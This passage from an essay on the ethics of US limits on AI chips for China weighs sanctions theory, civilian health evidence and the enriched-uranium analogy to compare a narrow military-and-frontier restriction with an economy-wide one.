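After the September summit, Trump said he believed America was ahead by at least a year, and perhaps two, which is close to the lead Anthropic hopes for. Yet he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out sharing the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He thought the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because they were behind.

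If he read the Chinese correctly, Anthropic is right that a country that is behind wants restraint more. But his reaction suggests that the country that is ahead wants it less, and an agreement needs both countries. He accepted the incident channel at the same summit, so a lead does not rule out talks on dangers to both countries. Another president might use the same lead differently.

The talks of 2025 and 2026 don't show which effect is stronger either, because estimates of the lead at the time range from two or three months to over a year. The case for caution is easier to judge, because it depends on how long Chinese laboratories need to match a particular model. Fewer chips in Chinese offices would lengthen that time only if the laboratories were also short of chips.

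## When is it right to hold back another country's economy?

Two people could agree on every estimate so far and still disagree about limiting AI use in China, because they differ on how far a government may put its own citizens' safety ahead of foreigners' prosperity. In the middle case, losing half its inference would cost China $88 billion in the fifth year. If, for illustration, the same limit cut the risk of a cyberattack costing Americans $5 trillion by one percentage point that year, the expected benefit would be $50 billion. Someone who counts Chinese and American losses equally would reject the limit, while someone who gives American losses twice the weight would accept it. But a dollar matters more to a poorer person, and output per person is about six times higher in the United States. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, an American's well-being would have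 to count more than ten times as much as a Chinese person's to justify the limit.

### How far a government may favour its own citizens

People who think a government may strongly favour its own citizens usually argue from the purpose of government. They say that Americans pay taxes to their government, obey its laws and can vote its leaders out, and that in return it owes them protection it doesn't owe people in China. Few would blame a parent for hiring a tutor for her own child when the money could have helped a stranger's, but she may not trip another child in a race so that hers can win. Most defenders of national partiality accept a limit of this kind, so they need to know whether withholding chips from China is more like declining to help a stranger's child or more like tripping one.

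Robert Goodin's 1988 essay *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* defends a weaker partiality toward compatriots. He thinks everyone has duties to everyone, and that states are a way of dividing up the work, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. On this view, Washington looks after Americans because Beijing should be looking after Chinese people, and that gives Washington no right to get in Beijing's way.

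Utilitarians count everyone equally and compare a policy with every alternative, including doing nothing. They needn't oppose a limit on chips, because if it prevented a war, Chinese people would be among those it saved. A common objection is that no government could meet this standard and stay in office.

On a third view, some acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm, and the philosopher Joy Gordon puts most sanctions in this group. Her *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999) argues that such sanctions use the suffering of innocent people to persuade a government, and so break Kant's principle that human beings are ends in themselves. Someone who agrees with her could accept a policy that cost Chinese civilians money as a side effect, but not one that worked by making them poorer, however safe it made Americans.

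Cécile Fabre's 2018 book *Economic Statecraft* draws on more than one of these views. According to Christian Barry's review, she holds that people have the same human rights wherever they live, including a presumptive right to trade across borders. They also have duties to protect one another's rights, but need make only moderate sacrifices to do so. On this account, Americans don't have to run a serious risk of attack so that Chinese firms can grow faster, and Chinese families don't have to accept large losses for a slight gain in American safety.

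### The tests for a just sanction

Philosophers who write about sanctions mostly borrow the tests for a just war. *When Are Economic Sanctions Morally Justified?* (Christie, Haydar and Lidén, 2022) lists just cause, proportionality, last resort and a reasonable chance of success. Other philosophers add that the policy must distinguish the people responsible for a wrong from everybody else.

These tests are hard to apply to chip controls. Most sanctions press a government to change its conduct and end when it does, but the chip limits come with no demand that Beijing could meet. Like an arms embargo, they work through what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* calls direct denial of resources.

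On the usual account, a just cause means stopping an actual or imminent attack, or extremely serious violations of human rights. Limits on AI are mostly preventive, so on a strict reading they fail this test. Gordon, in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine*, made this point about Iraq in the 1990s, when UN inspectors accused its government only of having the means to make chemical and biological weapons. Almost any country with a pharmaceutical industry has those means, and she cited the theologian John Howard Yoder's rule that an offence must be "actual, not only possible". A country with many AI chips similarly has the means to do harm, which under Yoder's rule is not enough.

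The strict reading makes sense for bombing, which kills people based on a guess. It makes less sense for refusing to sell weapons, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious reason to judge arms embargoes by the rules of war. A better rule would require stronger evidence of danger as the harm to civilians grows.

A policy must also be likely to succeed. The largest study of sanctions found that they achieved their stated aims about a third of the time. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined its cases and put the figure below 5%. These figures are weak evidence about limits on chips, which can succeed without any concession from Beijing if they reduce the dangerous uses of AI in China.

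The principle of necessity rules out a harmful measure when a milder one would achieve the same aim. Narrower measures, such as caps on the size of computing clusters, therefore count against a general limit unless there is good reason to think they would fail.

Under proportionality, all the harms count, including those to neutral countries and to the sender's own people, but only benefits that are part of the just cause count. Reviving an economy, for example, does not help to justify a war. By the same rule, the extra drugs and market share that America might gain from holding more of the world's chips could not help to justify a limit, and the tenfold advantage in AI workers that Heim describes would count only as far as it made people safer.

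The last test is whether harm to civilians is a side effect of the policy or the means by which it works. Bombing a weapons factory may kill people who live nearby, but their deaths don't help to destroy the factory. The just war theorist Michael Walzer adds that the attacker must make some sacrifice to reduce such deaths. In a siege, by contrast, the city surrenders because its people go hungry. Gordon thinks broad sanctions resemble sieges and, like them, hurt civilians most, since a besieged government feeds its army first. Beijing would probably also give scarce chips to its army first.

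Suppose Chinese hospitals and factories could get all the computing power they wanted, despite the restrictions, from a source that no soldier or laboratory could use. A government worried about frontier models would be relieved, but one that wanted a smaller Chinese economy would have failed.

Pattison (2015), in *The Morality of Sanctions*, gives this test less weight. He thinks intentions matter mainly for their effects. He also notes that Gordon drops her objection when sanctions would prevent the deaths of innocent people, which he thinks leaves little of the objection. In his view, the choice is often between sanctions, war and doing nothing, all of which hurt innocent people, and sanctions may distribute the harm more fairly. A chip limit does spread its cost thinly, at about $60 per person in the middle case, but some people would be harmed much more than that average suggests, such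 as a patient in a county hospital whose scan nobody reads properly.

### What sanctions do to civilians

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compares death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. It links sanctions that the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN to about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a range of 368,000 to 761,000. That is similar to some estimates of all deaths from war each year. Mortality among children under five rose by about 9%, and the effects generally grew the longer sanctions lasted.

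Countries under sanctions often already have failing economies and bad governments, which could explain some of the deaths. The researchers found no significant rise in mortality before sanctions began, which counts against that explanation, but they can't rule out the effects of a crisis that began at the same time. One of the researchers, Rodríguez, is also an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela.

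Other evidence points the same way but is less certain. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) found consistent harm in 21 of 27 usable studies, though nearly all had a high risk of bias. It excluded four more because they relied on surveys that had been accused of fraud. Sanctioned governments have a motive to exaggerate the harm, so Gordon's figure of 237,000 dead Iraqi children should be treated with some caution. *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh, 2026) found no clear break in Iran's life expectancy after decades of heavy sanctions, but Iranian patients have repeatedly struggled to find and afford medicine.

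The design of sanctions seems to matter. Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect from UN sanctions, though they could not rule one out. Sanctions on weapons had a significant effect in only two of seven age groups. These findings give some support to George Lopez's *More Ethical than Not* (1999), a reply to Gordon that blames poor design rather than sanctions as such. But *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions* argues that even targeted measures hurt marginalised people more than elites.

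Sanctions damage health mainly by cutting public revenue, blocking imports of food and medicine, and hindering aid agencies. A limit on chips does none of this directly. China could still export goods and import medicine, and the middle-case loss of 0.44% of output would not leave people hungry. Most of those affected would miss out on an improvement rather than lose something they already had. The ethicists Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers would let sanctions temporarily worsen civilians' daily lives, as long as nobody lost food, medicine or shelter. A chip limit could meet that condition today.

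Holding back another country's economy will be harder to justify as people there come to depend on AI. Think Global Health describes a study of 88 cases in which donors cut aid to put pressure on poorer countries. Infant mortality rose by 3.1% on average and maternal mortality by 6.4%, even though the donors had only withdrawn help. If a hospital builds its emergency department around a model running on rented chips, cutting off access to those chips in 2030 could do far more harm than never having supplied them.

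### Is refusing to sell a harm?

A company that refuses to sell its own goods leaves the buyer no worse off than if the company didn't exist. But the US government doesn't own the chips it bans from export, so a ban stops a willing seller such as Nvidia from trading with a willing buyer such as Alibaba. Fabre therefore treats sanctions as interference with a right to trade. In her view, a buyer can forfeit that right by using the goods to violate human rights, and a seller can forfeit it by supplying them for that purpose. By this standard, a police force that tracks dissidents has forfeited the right, but a hospital has not.

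She also thinks that doing wrongful harm is worse than allowing it, other things being equal. She therefore thinks governments should lean against sanctions when the evidence is unclear, and she favours "very limited, highly targeted" ones. Barry replies that a government whose companies trade with a regime is not a bystander, because the trade itself may support the regime's abuses. His example is buying a regime's natural resources, which treats the regime as their rightful owner. Selling a regime the chips that run its surveillance seems an even clearer contribution to abuses. *Dealing with Dictators* describes a broader argument that any trade can help keep dictators in power, which would apply to soybeans as much as to chips.

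Noam Zohar, drawing on Jewish tradition, argues that a state must not supply goods for wrongdoing, even if its refusal won't prevent the wrong. This is a good reason not to sell chips to the Chinese army or police, even though they could get them elsewhere. But if suspicion of misuse is enough to refuse a sale, the argument goes too far, because it would also rule out selling food, which soldiers need. Zohar saw this problem with oil, which heats homes and fuels tanks, and suggested sending troops to make sure that only civilians received it. Renting out chips under supervision would be a similar solution that doesn't require troops.

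The clean-hands argument also covers only what Americans supply. It gives Washington no reason to stop a Dutch company from selling to China. Blocking other sellers makes America's own refusal more serious, because the buyer can no longer turn to them. American companies dominate AI chips, so the Match Act's limits on allied toolmakers would come close to leaving China with no alternative.

A state imposes a secondary sanction when it penalises people outside its jurisdiction for trading with its target. *The Cambridge Handbook of Secondary Sanctions and International Law* (2025) notes that such measures may breach trade treaties and the rule against coercing other states. They may also exceed a state's jurisdiction if it has no meaningful connection with the people it penalises. The US government usually cites the American technology in foreign machines, a real but sometimes weak connection.

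Fabre defends some secondary sanctions. She thinks outsiders may enforce human rights even when neither the victim nor the offender is under their jurisdiction, according to Hecht's (2020) review of *Economic Statecraft*. That could justify stopping a foreign firm from equipping Chinese police, but not making a Dutch company give up sales to a Chinese carmaker so that America keeps its lead. If the Dutch government agrees for its own reasons, it has no complaint about coercion, but the carmaker is still worse off because it has lost another supplier.

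### The comparison with enriched uranium

Patel told Huang that chips were like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and America doesn't want to export. He also recalled that Amodei had compared chip sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Huang replied that China could make the chips itself, and that the same argument would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity.

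America sends enriched uranium abroad as fuel for power stations, and the American company Westinghouse designed four reactors that started up in China in 2018. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members agree to share equipment, materials and knowledge for it. Five countries, including China, may keep their weapons for now but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

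The comparison supports narrow restrictions much better than total ones. A similar bargain for AI would give China plenty of computing power for hospitals and factories in return for inspections and limits on dangerous models. Neither government has proposed such a deal.

Such a bargain would be harder to police than the nuclear one. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. They also know that a bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of material. Chips have no equivalent of either figure. The same H200 can read medical scans or search for software flaws, and each extra chip only lets its owner do a little more. The closest thing to enrichment is the number of chips linked together, but that number doesn't indicate the danger from thousands of hacking agents running separately.

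A total ban on AI chips is harder to defend as proportionate than a ban on bomb-grade uranium. A country without uranium can make electricity from coal or sunlight, but a country without AI chips has no good substitute for them, so a chip ban harms civilians more. Chips also cannot destroy a city in a second, as a nuclear bomb can.

Finally, most countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and got something in return. India never joined, partly because it objected to a rule that let five countries keep nuclear weapons while barring all other members from having them. China could make the same objection to a limit that left the best AI to the United States.

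### Judging two policies

The table applies the tests to a policy against military and frontier uses and to one against AI use across China's economy.

| Test | Military and frontier uses | The whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Strong against the army and police, weaker against frontier models, whose dangers lie mostly ahead | Weak, since a factory's use of AI attacks nobody |
| Likely success | Fair for large training clusters, poor for an army that needs few chips | Fair for agents until the early 2030s, poor for chatbots |
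| Necessity | Passes if the rules are no stricter than the danger requires | Fails as long as a narrower rule would work |
| Proportionality | Probably passes, because civilians keep most of their AI | Fails in the middle case unless the danger is very great |
| Harm to civilians | A side effect | The means, if the aim is a smaller economy |

The narrow policy is better by nearly every criterion, and people with any of the three views about partiality could support it. Its weak point is that it may not work. If the army always has enough chips and Chinese laboratories catch up within months, civilians are harmed for almost no benefit. Zohar's argument would still forbid sales to the army and police, but it would not justify rules for everyone else.

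The verdict would also change if officials made the narrow rule too broad. Requiring licences to rent about 750 chips affects both laboratories and companies that want agents for their staff. Under Walzer's condition, Washington would have to accept some risk or expense to spare those companies, for example by raising the threshold or approving civilian licences quickly.

The whole-economy policy fails mainly because it is such an indirect way to weaken the military. The military receives 2% of output, so ordinary Chinese people would lose about $49 for every dollar it lost. The verdict would change if cutting the supply of chips to offices also cut the supply to laboratories or weapons programmes, and if no narrower rule could keep chips out of them. The shortage in offices would then be a side effect of the only policy that worked. The evidence that a shortage would reach laboratories is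 mixed, since customers crowded out research at Alibaba, but Tencent put its own model first.

A much greater danger could also change the answer. For someone who counts everyone equally and allows for the difference in incomes, the limit in the opening example would have to cut the yearly risk of that $5 trillion attack by about 11 percentage points, not one, to be justified. A reduction that large is conceivable if Anthropic is right that a few years will decide who holds a lasting military advantage, but not if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did.

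If China attacked Taiwan, the United States would have the just cause it now lacks, and Pattison's argument would apply in full, because the alternatives would be war or letting the attack succeed. But a limit on chips would work too slowly to help much in a war that had already begun.

Despite these facts, anyone who thinks it is always wrong to use civilians' losses to pressure their government would still reject a policy meant to slow China's growth. The same person could accept an identical rule from a government that only wanted to stop the army, provided that it granted every exemption it safely could. By that standard, the November rule's exemption for recommender systems counts in Washington's favour, but the rule has no exemption for a clinic's AI assistant, which counts against Washington.
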